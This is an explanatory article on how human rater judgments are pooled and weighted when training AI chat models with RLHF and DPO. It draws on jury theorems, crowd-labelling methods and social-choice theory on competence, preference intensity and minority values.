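# Weighting human feedback by competence, intensity or deliberation when training AI

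## How ratings train a model and where weights enter

Companies train AI chat models partly on human judgments. People called raters compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a training procedure then adjusts the model to write more answers like the ones they marked. The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters often disagree, but all their judgments go into training a single model, so each rater's judgment has some weight in the result, even if nobody chose that weight.

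Several proposals would set the weights on human feedback deliberately. They could give more weight to raters who know more about a subject, to raters who care more about the outcome, or to the views people hold after they have read about a question and discussed it. All of these conflict with the democratic idea that each person counts once. A weight can correct mistakes about facts or change whose values prevail, and distinguishing these effects requires some idea of where the weight enters the training.

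### From one comparison to a trained model

A participant in PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with language models, asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions can change. The participant preferred GPT-4's answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) work through this case in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. The model is trained on the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer, but not on the reason for the choice, which may have been the correct name or the note of caution.

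Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how RLHF turns many such clicks into a model in three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions. They then collect comparisons and use them to build a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number.

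The link between scores and clicks is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every answer's score doesn't change the probabilities.

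Developers fit the scores by computing a loss for each comparison, −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), and adjusting the reward model to minimize the average loss. If the model already scores the winner two points above the loser, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the winner two points below, the loss is 2.13 and the adjustment is larger.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score, with a strength usually written β, when the language model diverges from its starting version. Without the penalty, the language model tends to produce odd text that the reward model overrates.

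Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The best possible solution to the penalised problem has a known form: the new probability of an answer is its old probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, this expresses the score r through the ratio of new to old probability, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's. So the Bradley–Terry formula can take the language model's own probabilities in place of scores:

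loss = −log σ(β log[new(winner) / old(winner)] − β log[new(loser) / old(loser)]).

Each step of direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. The change is largest when the model currently ranks the two answers in the wrong order. Both methods add up one loss per comparison, so a developer can apply weights the same way in either, by multiplying any of those losses by a chosen number.

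RLHF is now one of three parts of this stage of training, according to Lambert. The other two are training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Human comparisons mostly shape style and other preferences that are hard to quantify. If that is right, reasonable people can disagree about much of what raters still decide.

### An unweighted pool has weights anyway

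Standard training ignores who gave each rating. *PEBS* (2026), a paper on differences between raters, notes that the usual pooled objective drops the index that identifies them. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the underlying assumption that raters are interchangeable and that their disagreements are noise around a shared truth. This assumption is reasonable for a factual question, such as the name of a president, but much less reasonable for how blunt a chatbot should be.

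Putting the raters back in shows what the pooling does. Let rater i supply nᵢ comparisons, let Lᵢ be the average loss over those comparisons, and let wᵢ be the rater's weight. The training objective is then

L = (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … ).

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) write the objective this way in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. Ordinary pooling is the special case in which each rater's weight, wᵢ, equals nᵢ, the number of comparisons they supplied. If three raters supply 100, 10 and 10 comparisons, the first has 83% of the influence and the others have 8% each. Averaging within each rater first, and then giving everyone a weight of 1, gives each rater one third of the influence. Sana and colleagues call this "one person, one voice".

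The difference can reverse what a model learns from the same ratings. Suppose all 120 comparisons set a brief answer against a thorough one, the first rater always picks the brief answer, and the other two always pick the thorough one. The fitted probability that the brief answer wins equals its weighted share of the vote. With pooling, it gets five sixths of the vote and scores 1.6 points higher than the thorough answer. If each rater has a weight of one third, it gets one third of the vote and scores 0.7 points lower. The next training step enlarges the gap by multiplying the odds of the brief answer by e^(gap/β). At β = 0.1, that factor is nearly ten million under pooling and about one in a thousand under equal weights.

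In real pools, some raters supply far more comparisons than others. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes the workforce at Anthropic. About 30 select workers did the high-priority tasks, roughly half of them hired through the freelance site Upwork and half through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The Mechanical Turk workers usually produced 80 to 85% of this group's weekly comparisons, because they opted in to more work and were paid per task, which encouraged quicker conversations. If every comparison counted equally, the average Mechanical Turk worker would have counted four to six times as much as the average Upwork worker.

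Pooling is still reasonable if the raters share one set of preferences and differ only through random slips. Every comparison is then equally informative, whoever made it, and dividing by counts wastes data. In the three-rater example, an average that gives each rater a third of the weight is about as noisy as one built on 43 comparisons, when 120 are available. The choice therefore depends on why raters disagree. A prolific rater deserves more influence if everyone is trying to find the same answer, but if raters want different things, pooling gives that rater a larger vote just for having more spare time.

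Another option is to even out the number of labels per rater when collecting the data. *Whose Preferences?* (2024), a study of how people judge fairness, started from an earlier dataset whose raters had given unequal numbers of labels, and its researchers gathered new data to control each person's influence. When they merged the old and new data to train better-performing models, they lost information about the raters' education and personal opinions, because the old dataset lacked it.

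The 83% is a share of the training objective and doesn't directly measure influence on the model. A rater whose judgments match everyone else's will hardly change the model, whatever their weight. Raters also see different prompts, so one person's hundred comparisons may cover subjects that nobody else rated. Weights matter most when raters have judged similar things and disagree.

Hidden weights can remain even when counts are equal. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that, for data that follow a bell curve, standard fitting recovers an average of people's different preferences in which each person's weight is the typical slope of the logistic curve at that person's own score differences. The slope is 0.25 where someone is indifferent, 0.10 at a difference of two points and 0.02 at four, so people with strong preferences get less weight. A click records which answer a person preferred but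 not how strongly they preferred it.

Prompts can also be weighted by accident. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, raters ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The developers averaged the pairs within each prompt, the same correction as dividing by a rater's count. Lambert explains that they did this partly to keep prompts with long rankings from dominating.

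*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes a "hidden ballot" in the loss function. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that fitting one reward model to diverse people combines their preferences in a rather opaque way. Halpern and colleagues identify the voting rule as Borda count. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda score, the chance that a randomly drawn rater prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Weights set how likely each rater is to be drawn.

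Screening raters, for example with an entry test, is a form of weighting, because anyone the developer turns away has a weight of zero. Random exclusion can also be equivalent to weighting. Sana and colleagues prove that training on a panel chosen by lottery has, on average, the same objective as keeping every rater and weighting each by their chance of selection. Majority voting excludes raters from individual items. When three of four raters prefer A and the developer records only "A", the fourth rater has a weight of zero on that item.

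### Competence, intensity and deliberation

The MultiPref dataset shows what deliberate weights could be based on. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it has 10,461 pairs of answers, and four people judged each pair: two with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. They also recorded how strongly they preferred one answer to the other.

Competence weighting gives more weight to raters with more expertise or a better record of reliability. A developer using MultiPref could count each graduate's judgment twice, so that the graduates' choice wins when the two graduates prefer one answer and the other two raters prefer another.

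Diplomas are only one measure of a rater's competence. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes multiplying each rater's loss by a reliability score built from consistency checks, such as whether the rater gives the same answer on another occasion or when the wording changes. A rater can pass these checks and still be wrong. The score also depends heavily on how the developer combines the checks. A rater who scores 0.9 on three checks and 0.3 on a fourth gets a weight of 0.75 if the developer uses the plain average, but 0.3 if the developer uses the minimum.

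Other researchers build reliability into the Bradley–Terry formula itself. In the version that Liu and colleagues describe, each rater has a number that multiplies the difference between the two answers' scores. A rater with a value of zero chooses at random, while one with a high value nearly always picks the higher-scoring answer. Because the scores are the same for all raters, someone who reliably wants something different from the rest will look careless.

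Intensity weighting gives a judgment more weight the more strongly the rater cares about it. A developer could count a clear preference twice and a slight one once.

This kind of weight applies to single comparisons, so it varies within one person's work, and it encourages raters to exaggerate. A rater who marks everything as a clear preference would double their influence, unless the developer rescales the weights so that each person's average is 1. One rater's "clear" may also be another's "slight". *PEBS* addresses the general form of this problem by estimating how each rater uses the scale. For Llama 2, Meta instead required a strongly preferred answer to lead by a wider margin before the loss would fall. Lambert reports that the company dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

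Deliberation weighting gives more weight to the views people hold after learning about and discussing an issue than to their first reactions. A developer could have raters compare answers about assisted dying, brief them on the issue, let them argue in small groups, and then have them compare the answers again, counting the second comparisons three times as heavily as the first.

Weighting by deliberation assigns a weight to each occasion on which a person gives a judgment, so nobody has to rank one rater above another. The same person may appear twice in the data with opposite judgments. The results then depend a good deal on who writes the briefing that raters receive.

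### What a rater's judgment is for

Whether each of these weights is right depends on the raters' job, which is not always the same. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters that developers tend to treat as one.

In the first, which Coyne calls extension, raters stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every case. A good rater answers as the designers would, and the designers can overrule the rater freely. InstructGPT's developers acknowledged this, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". Weighting raters by their agreement with the company makes sense here.

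Raters may instead supply evidence, which gives the designers a reason to change their minds. When the evidence concerns a fact, experts should have priority, and a developer may leave others out. Evidence can also concern what the community thinks, such as whether a word offends people. The raters then work like the sample in an opinion poll and need no special qualifications.

In the third role, authority, raters act as a "mini-legislature" whose decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer believes it is wrong. A lone rater does not have this authority. Coyne argues that a group has it only if the group is a random or representative selection of the public and the developer has in some way agreed to be bound by its decision. Disagreement among such raters does not mean the data is bad. Choosing raters because they agree with the designers would destroy the independence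 that gives their decision its authority. A company that did this and still presented the result as the public's choice would be shifting responsibility onto people who never had the power to decide.

Coyne's examples show how the same weight can suit one role and not another. Suppose a pharmacist and two people with no medical training judge whether a model has given the correct dosage of a drug. The pharmacist's judgment counts three times, so she outvotes the other two when they disagree with her. Coyne classes judgments about dosage as evidence about facts, and the triple weight suits that role because there is a correct dose, the pharmacist is more likely to know it, and the other two presumably want it too.

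Suppose the rater is a scholar of elections instead of a pharmacist, and the question is whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Coyne assigns this case to authority. There is a fact about who won, but the public has a claim to be heard on whether a widely used system should state it. The scholar's knowledge makes her more reliable about the result, but it doesn't entitle her to a larger share in deciding how the model should behave. With triple weight, she could override two citizens who also know that Joe Biden won and disagree with her only about whether the model should say so.

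Both examples mix questions of fact and values. The election case includes a factual question with a settled answer, and expertise could properly count for more there. The dosage case includes the question of whether the model should give the figure to an anonymous user who may be planning to take too much, which is a question of values. A rater choosing between two answers judges both kinds of question with one click, much as the PRISM participant's click covered both the right name and the cautious tone.

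Coyne's remedy is to ask about accuracy and appropriate behaviour separately, with different raters, instructions and rules for combining their judgments. The pharmacist's rating could then count three times on the dose and once on whether to disclose it. This takes more computing, and somebody still has to decide how much accuracy should count when it conflicts with the other scores. Coyne doesn't settle this, but notes that the decision could belong to the designers, to people with relevant evidence, or to representatives of the public.

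## What theory says about giving competent raters more weight

The choice to count the pharmacist's vote three times was arbitrary. If a question has a correct answer and we know how often she and the other raters are right, we can use probability theory to calculate how much her vote should count.

### The best weights when competence is known

The theory starts with the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who studied the verdicts of juries in 1785. Suppose a group votes between two options, one of them correct, and each member independently picks the correct one with the same probability p, which is above one half. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority is right more often as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%. If members are right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of five is right 68% of the time, and it takes 41 members to reach 90%. *Thirteen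 Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) points out that if members are right 80% of the time, thirteen are enough to pass 99%. When p is below one half, larger groups do worse.

Condorcet's voters are all equally good. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the best rule for a group whose members differ. Each vote gets the weight

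w = log(p / (1 − p)),

and the option with the larger total wins. The fraction is the odds that the voter is right. With natural logarithms, someone who is right half the time gets a weight of 0, 60% gives 0.41, 90% gives 2.20 and 99% gives 4.60. A person who is right only 10% of the time gets −2.20, because the opposite of their answer is right 90% of the time. If errors are independent and both options were equally likely at the outset, no other rule is right more often.

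The logarithm comes from the way independent evidence combines. Suppose an expert who is right 90% of the time picks answer A, while four laypeople, each right 60% of the time, pick B. If A is correct, the chance of seeing these votes is 0.9 × 0.4⁴, or 2.3%. If B is correct, the chance is 0.1 × 0.6⁴, or 1.3%. So A is still more likely to be correct, at odds of about 1.8 to 1. The expert's vote multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by 9, and each layperson's vote multiplies them by 1.5. Taking logarithms turns these factors into weights that can be added.

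The expert's weight is about 5.4 times a layperson's. The four laypeople's combined weight is 1.62, less than the expert's 2.20, so under the best rule the expert decides every question and the group is right 90% of the time. With equal votes, the group is right 78.6% of the time. When the expert is right, a correct majority needs at least two of the four laypeople to be right, which happens 82.1% of the time. When the expert is wrong, it needs at least three, which happens 47.5% of the time.

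A larger crowd can overrule the expert. Five laypeople who all disagree with the expert narrowly lose, since their combined odds are 1.5⁵, or 7.6, and the expert's are 9. Six win, though there is only a 56% chance that they are right. In a bigger crowd, the side opposing the expert needs a lead of at least six among the laypeople, so with twenty laypeople it needs at least 13 votes. That weighted group of 21 is right 92.3% of the time, compared with 86.1% if everyone has one vote.

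An expert adds more to a group's accuracy over many questions than the ratio of weights suggests. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) proves that the group's error is small exactly when the sum of (p − ½) × w over its members is large, where p is a member's chance of being right and w is their weight. The expert adds 0.88 to this sum and a layperson adds 0.04, so by this measure one expert is worth about 22 laypeople.

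The best weight for a person depends only on that person's competence, but their power to change the outcome also depends on who else is in the group. In Shapley and Grofman's example, three people are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, and the best rule lets the 70% person decide alone. If the 55% person improves to 65%, simple majority voting becomes one of the best rules.

The weights don't have to be precise. In a group with two experts who are right 90% of the time and three laypeople who are right 60% of the time, giving each expert three votes produces the same decisions as giving them the optimal 5.4. The experts prevail when they agree, and the majority of the laypeople decides when they don't. This makes the group right 92.7% of the time, compared with 87.7% under equal votes. Similarly, if the pharmacist is right 90% of the time and the two people beside her 60%, three votes work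 as well as 5.4, since any weight above two lets her decide. Shapley and Grofman add that simple majority rule may be close to the best rule in large groups.

### Estimating competence without an answer key

The simplest way to estimate p is to test the rater. If a rater gets k of m test questions right, the natural estimate is k/m, but a rater who gets ten out of ten would then have infinite weight and could outvote any number of others. Berend and Kontorovich study a cruder weight, k/m − ½, which works even with one test question but can't take full advantage of a single outstanding expert. They also study a Bayesian rule, which starts from a prior guess about competence. If that guess treats every level of competence as equally likely, a rater who gets ten out of ten has a weight of 2.4.

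Often there are no known correct answers to check raters against. Grofman and colleagues report a theorem about marking a true-false exam without an answer key: how far a person's agreement with the majority exceeds 50% is roughly proportional to how far their accuracy exceeds 50%. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already developed a fuller method for medical records, where several observers may record different things about the same patient and the truth is unknown.

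Their method alternates between estimating how accurate each rater is and estimating which answers are correct. It usually starts by treating the majority's answer to each question as correct and counting how often each rater gives it. It then recalculates the probability that each answer is correct, giving more weight to the more accurate raters. It uses these probabilities to update the raters' accuracies and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. The full version keeps a table of errors for each rater, which Toloka's *DawidSkene*, the documentation for a software version, calls an error matrix. The table can show that a rater often calls safe answers unsafe but rarely makes the opposite mistake.

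Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal answer the same 100 two-way questions. They all agree on 50. Ann is the odd one out on 10, Ben on 15 and Cal on 25. If the majority answer is taken as correct, they are right 90%, 85% and 75% of the time. At those rates, Ann has a 35% chance of being right when the other two disagree with her. Re-estimating everyone's accuracy using such probabilities, instead of assuming the majority is right, lowers the estimates to 89%, 82% and 70%. With further rounds, the estimates settle at 93%, 79% and 67%, and Ann's chance of being right when she stands alone rises to 64%.

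This works because the raters' accuracies can be worked out from how often they agree. Ann and Ben agree on 75 questions, Ann and Cal on 65, and Ben and Cal on 60. If their errors are independent and each of them is right more than half the time, only one set of accuracies produces those three numbers. But the data would look the same if Ann, Ben and Cal were right 7%, 21% and 33% of the time and every correct answer were the opposite of what the method had concluded. Starting from the majority's answers steers the method away from that solution.

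*Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill and colleagues, 2009) extended the method by estimating how hard each question is. In its model, a rater is right with probability σ(ability × easiness). A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on a question with an easiness of 1, but only 62% of the time at an easiness of 0.25. Missing a question that most people miss therefore lowers a rater's estimated ability only slightly. A rater who is systematically wrong has a negative ability.

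Both methods need several people to answer the same question. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, note that projects on a fixed budget often collect only one label per item, which leaves nothing to aggregate. Preference models get around this by comparing each rater with the reward model, which has learned from everyone's judgments on similar prompts. They use the Bradley–Terry formula with a reliability number for each rater, written β:

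P(rater i prefers A to B) = σ(βᵢ × (r(A) − r(B))).

This β is closely related to the log-odds weight and unrelated to the penalty strength in RLHF. The log-odds that a rater picks the higher-scoring answer equal β times the gap in scores. With a gap of one point, the expert in the earlier example has a β of 2.20 and the layperson 0.41. While the reward model still scores two answers equally, the expert's choice pushes the scores apart 5.4 times as strongly as the layperson's.

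Developers can fit the scores and the βs together. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) finds that, during training, a rater's β rises if their choices agree with the current scores, moves towards zero if the choices look random, and becomes negative if they consistently oppose the scores. A rater's apparent quality therefore depends on what the reward model has already learned. Here too, reversing the sign of every score and every β leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the researchers have to assume that reliable raters outnumber those who are consistently wrong.

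Using a single β per rater also assumes that each person is equally good at everything. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, let β depend on the question as well as the rater. They tested this with four simulated teachers, each an expert on a different part of a task, who compared short clips of simulated machines. A walking robot earned an average reward of 259 when teachers were chosen at random and 890 when the most expert teacher answered each question. In a pole-balancing task the averages were 396 and 756, although results varied widely over the five runs. The researchers gave the program each teacher's β, so the experiment shows how much knowing people's specialities could help, but not how to discover them. Some questions fell outside every teacher's speciality, and choosing the best teacher doesn't help much with those. Liu and colleagues describe later models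 that estimate a separate reliability for each type of prompt, or predict it from a rater's background.

### Raters who share their mistakes

All these weights assume that raters' errors are independent, but preventing raters from talking to each other doesn't ensure this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never meet can still make the same mistakes because they saw the same misleading evidence, learned the same methods or worked under the same conditions. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, say this is true of arguably all courtroom cases and many expert panels. In the extreme case, where everyone relies on one source that is right with probability p, the majority is also right with probability p, however many people vote.

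Weaker correlations between errors also considerably reduce a crowd's effective size. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for averaged numerical estimates, in which J judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, six laypeople are worth three independent ones, and even an infinite crowd is worth only five. The formula is only a rough guide to votes, but it suggests that a lay crowd with moderately similar errors might never outweigh the 90% expert, because doing so took six independent laypeople.

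Estimating competence from agreement makes the problem worse. Suppose Ben and Cal start looking up every answer on the same website. They now agree on every question, and Dawid and Skene's method scores them as infallible, even if the website is often wrong and Ann is usually right when she disagrees with it. In a thesis on medical observers and tests, Torrance (1994) found the same bias. When some observers' errors depended on each other, the method underestimated their error rates and overestimated those of the independent observers.

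Shapley and Grofman's remedy is to put people with linked errors into blocs, find the best rule within each bloc, and then weight each bloc as if it were one voter. Ben and Cal would share a single vote. To do this, the developer has to know whose errors are linked, and raters don't usually report which website they used.

### When a minority's values look like errors

Daniels-Koch and Freedman define expertise as the ability to judge reliably according to one's own underlying preferences. By that definition, a person with unusual values who applies them consistently is an expert. But because all raters share one set of scores, the model can adjust only β for that person.

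Suppose ten raters each compare 100 pairs of answers to requests for feedback on short stories. In each pair, one answer is blunt and the other gentle, and both are equally accurate. Seven raters prefer blunt feedback and three prefer gentle. All ten are careful, and each picks the kind they prefer 95% of the time.

Dawid and Skene's method starts by assuming the majority is right, and the majority favours the blunt answer in nearly every pair. The seven raters then appear to be right about 95% of the time and the other three about 5%. The seven get weights of 2.94 and the three get −2.94, so when one of the three chooses a gentle answer, the method counts it as evidence that the blunt answer is correct.

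The same thing happens to the reward model. In ordinary training, the blunt answers win 68% of the comparisons and score 0.75 points higher. If the model can also fit a β for each rater, it can give the seven a β of 1 and the three a β of −1, and the blunt answers' lead grows to 2.94 points. The average loss falls from 0.63 to 0.20, so a developer who judges models by how well they predict the clicks would prefer the model with fitted βs. If the developer forbids negative values, the model gives the three a β of zero, and the lead is still 2.94 points.

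More comparisons of this kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because a rater with a β of −1 who shares everyone's scores makes exactly the same choices as a rater with a β of 1 whose scores are the opposite. We can't tell from the three raters' clicks whether they are wrong about everything or just like gentle feedback.

The minority can also lose influence on factual questions. Suppose the ten raters also compare 100 pairs in which one answer contains a factual error, and each rater spots it 95% of the time. Over all 200 pairs, the three agree with the majority about half the time, as they would if they chose at random. Giving each rater a single weight would therefore discard three good fact-checkers because of their taste in feedback. Estimating competence separately for facts and tone restores their weight on facts, but their estimated competence on tone is still 5%.

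Real scores can be just as ambiguous. In one dataset that Ghiasvand and colleagues use, 4,048 crowd workers judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, and their agreement with the reference answers ranged from 9% to 100%. Coin flips would produce about 50%, so a worker at 9% was probably doing something systematic, unless they judged only a few comments. They may have misread the instructions or had a different idea of what an attack is. Ghiasvand and colleagues' method is for disagreement that reflects unreliability, and they distinguish it from work that tries to preserve disagreement. A developer has to decide which kind of disagreement a dataset contains before choosing a method.

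The theorem doesn't justify treating the three as incompetent, because Nitzan and Paroush state it for people "with identical objectives" who differ only in ability, and the ten raters have different objectives. Shapley and Grofman suggest applying the theory where no answer is correct in itself by defining the correct choice as the one that a majority of an infinitely large population would make. The three would then be poor guides to what most people want, and someone predicting majority opinion could reasonably give their answers less weight. But predicting how a vote would go doesn't show that the minority's votes should count for less.

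According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, jury theorems require only some fact about correctness that doesn't depend on the voting. Questions of value could therefore have correct answers too, and some people could be better at finding them. But a developer would still have to find out who those people are. Agreement with the majority can identify them only if most people already judge well, which is in dispute when a minority objects.

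### Anchor questions and groups of raters

Developers can keep values out of the competence estimate by measuring competence only on anchor questions, whose answers they already know. The three raters who like gentle feedback would pass a factual test as easily as the other seven. All ten would then have the same weight, and the disagreement about tone would again be a vote of seven to three. Anchor questions also show which of two mirror-image solutions is correct.

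Anchors require many extra judgments, however. If a rater gets 60 of 100 anchors right, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%, and the right weight anywhere from 0 to 0.85. Testing ten raters this way takes 1,000 judgments on questions whose answers are already known, as many as the whole set of story comparisons. The best raters are especially hard to measure because they make so few mistakes. Someone who is right 99% of the time misses only about one anchor in a hundred, and Berend and Kontorovich's guarantees require more test questions as errors become rarer.

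Anchors also have to resemble the questions that matter. A rater's score on a test of drug doses is weak evidence of whether they can spot a bug in a program. Tone has no neutral answer key, so if a developer marks the blunt answers as correct, the weights measure agreement with the developer.

A developer can instead fit a model with several groups of raters, each with its own scores. The seven and the three would then be two groups of reliable people, and a careless rater in either group could still have a low β. This takes more data, because the smaller group's scores rest on 300 comparisons instead of 1,000, which makes their margin of error about 1.8 times as large. The developer also has to allow enough groups that a small minority doesn't still look incompetent. But if there are too many, a few people who misread the instructions can be mistaken for a group with its own values. The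 developer can't tell a reversed rater from one with opposite tastes by their clicks, and may have to ask people why they chose as they did.

Even a good model of the groups doesn't determine what the chatbot should be trained to do. Liu and colleagues list several possible targets: an average over everyone, separate scores for subgroups, a personalised model, and a compromise that holds up across groups. A company that wants a single chatbot has to decide how much the seven and the three should each count. Weighting raters by log(p/(1−p)) can't settle that, because neither group is making a mistake.

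## What theory says about counting strength of preference

Suppose three people mildly prefer answer A (strength 1 each) and two strongly prefer answer B (strength 3 each). A wins a majority vote, but B wins six to three if we add up the strengths. As with the ten raters who disagreed about blunt and gentle feedback, nobody is making a mistake, so we can't use accuracy to choose between the two methods.

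The two methods disagree only if the minority cares enough more than the majority to make up for its smaller numbers. Here, B has the larger total when its supporters care, on average, more than 1.5 times as much as A's supporters. For gentle feedback to win, the three raters who like it would have to care more than 2.3 times as much as the seven who like blunt feedback.

### Adding one person's strength to another's

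In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He proved that no such rule can always respect unanimous preferences, avoid making one person a dictator, and rank any two options using only people's rankings of those two. These rules don't take strength of preference into account. If three people rank A first and two rank B first, the rule receives the same rankings however strongly each person feels. Arrow left strength out because he thought comparing one person's satisfaction with another's was meaningless.

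The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 for adding up people's strengths of preference. He proved that if a group's preferences follow the standard axioms for choice under risk, and the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then the group must be maximizing a weighted sum of its members' utilities. A utility is a number for how much a person values an outcome. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) relies on this theorem.

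The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A person's choices between gambles can show how much more one difference between options matters to that person than another. For example, someone who is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin flip between A and C values B halfway between the other two. But dividing all of a person's utilities by three, or by any other positive number, doesn't change any choice that person would make. If we divide the B supporters' strengths by three, A now wins the sum by three to two.

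Adding strengths therefore requires a common unit, but not a common zero, since only the difference between A and B matters. We could stretch everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1, measure them in money, or give each person the same budget of points to spend. Each method builds in an assumption about people. The first, for example, assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake overall, which is false if an answer about food ingredients goes to one person with a nut allergy and four without.

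### The limits of comparisons from a single person

Comparisons of answers can leave out how strongly a person prefers one to another, and this can matter even when there is only one person to please. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method using only such comparisons can always find the model a person likes best.

The proof uses two models and two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to a medical question, and the second gives the better answer to a request for a poem. Two hypothetical users agree on which answer is better in both cases, but one cares more about the medical question and would choose the first model, while the other cares more about the poem and would choose the second. Their comparisons are identical, so the training method has to produce the same model for both, and one of them gets the model they wouldn't choose.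 Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't help.

The problem disappears if a single model can give the better answer to both prompts. In practice, training often involves trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 examples during a DPO run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the overall loss fell.

Whitfill and Slocum interpret the preference in the theorem as the developer's own, and write that they are "not facing a social choice problem", so the theorem doesn't show that people with strong preferences should outvote others. In Coyne's terms, their raters extend the designers' judgment. A rater who marks a medical error as fifty times more important than a clumsy rhyme helps the developer set priorities between prompts. If we make every rater's weights average 1, we can use this information without giving anyone a larger total weight.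 Whitfill and Slocum collect the information by asking raters how much they would pay for the better answer, and report gains from training on these amounts.

### What choice frequencies reveal about strength

The Bradley–Terry formula estimates strength of preference by treating the consistency of people's choices as a measure of how much better one answer is than another. The more consistently people choose A over B, the further it scores A above B.

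Whitfill and Slocum object that people can be just as consistent about trivial differences. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and accurate health advice to dangerous advice. The choice frequencies are about the same, so the formula gives both improvements about the same value. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, which isn't enough to calculate a frequency.

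Pooling several people's choices can also distort strength of preference. Suppose our five people choose according to the formula, with each person's strength as the difference in scores. Each A supporter picks A 73% of the time, and each B supporter picks B 95% of the time. A then wins only 46% of all comparisons, so the reward model scores B higher, which matches the result of summing strengths. But B's lead is only 0.17 points, while the five people's true differences average 0.6 in B's favor.

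This works only because people with mild preferences sometimes choose against them. If we triple everyone's consistency, the A supporters pick A 95% of the time and the B supporters almost never pick it. A then wins 57% of the comparisons and gets the higher score, although nobody's relative strength of feeling has changed. With perfect consistency, A wins 60%, as in a majority vote. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that choices no longer reveal the intensity of people's preferences when they follow those preferences perfectly.

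Strength of preference is also hard to separate from competence. In models that give each rater a reliability score, doubling the strength of a rater's preferences has the same effect on the rater's predicted choices as doubling the score. A developer who means to give more weight to careful raters may therefore be giving it to those who care more.

Adding more answers doesn't reliably measure strength of preference. Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda scores, which depend on how each answer does against all the others, so a new answer can change the ranking of A and B even if nobody changes their mind about them. Suppose our five people are perfectly consistent, and we add a copy of B with one typo, which all five rank just below B. If raters compare every pair equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 100% against its copy, or 70% on average,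 so B now gets the higher score. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-duplicates, but the developer has to decide which answers count as near-duplicates.

### How much average welfare comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the results can be when a method uses only comparisons. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted model could give people to the average utility of the model the method produces. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means people may get only half the average utility that was possible.

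In their model, everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with each difference in utility multiplied by a number, c, that measures how consistently they choose. Using the same c for everyone assumes that strength of preference can be compared between people.

If each person supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

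(c / 2) × (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c)).

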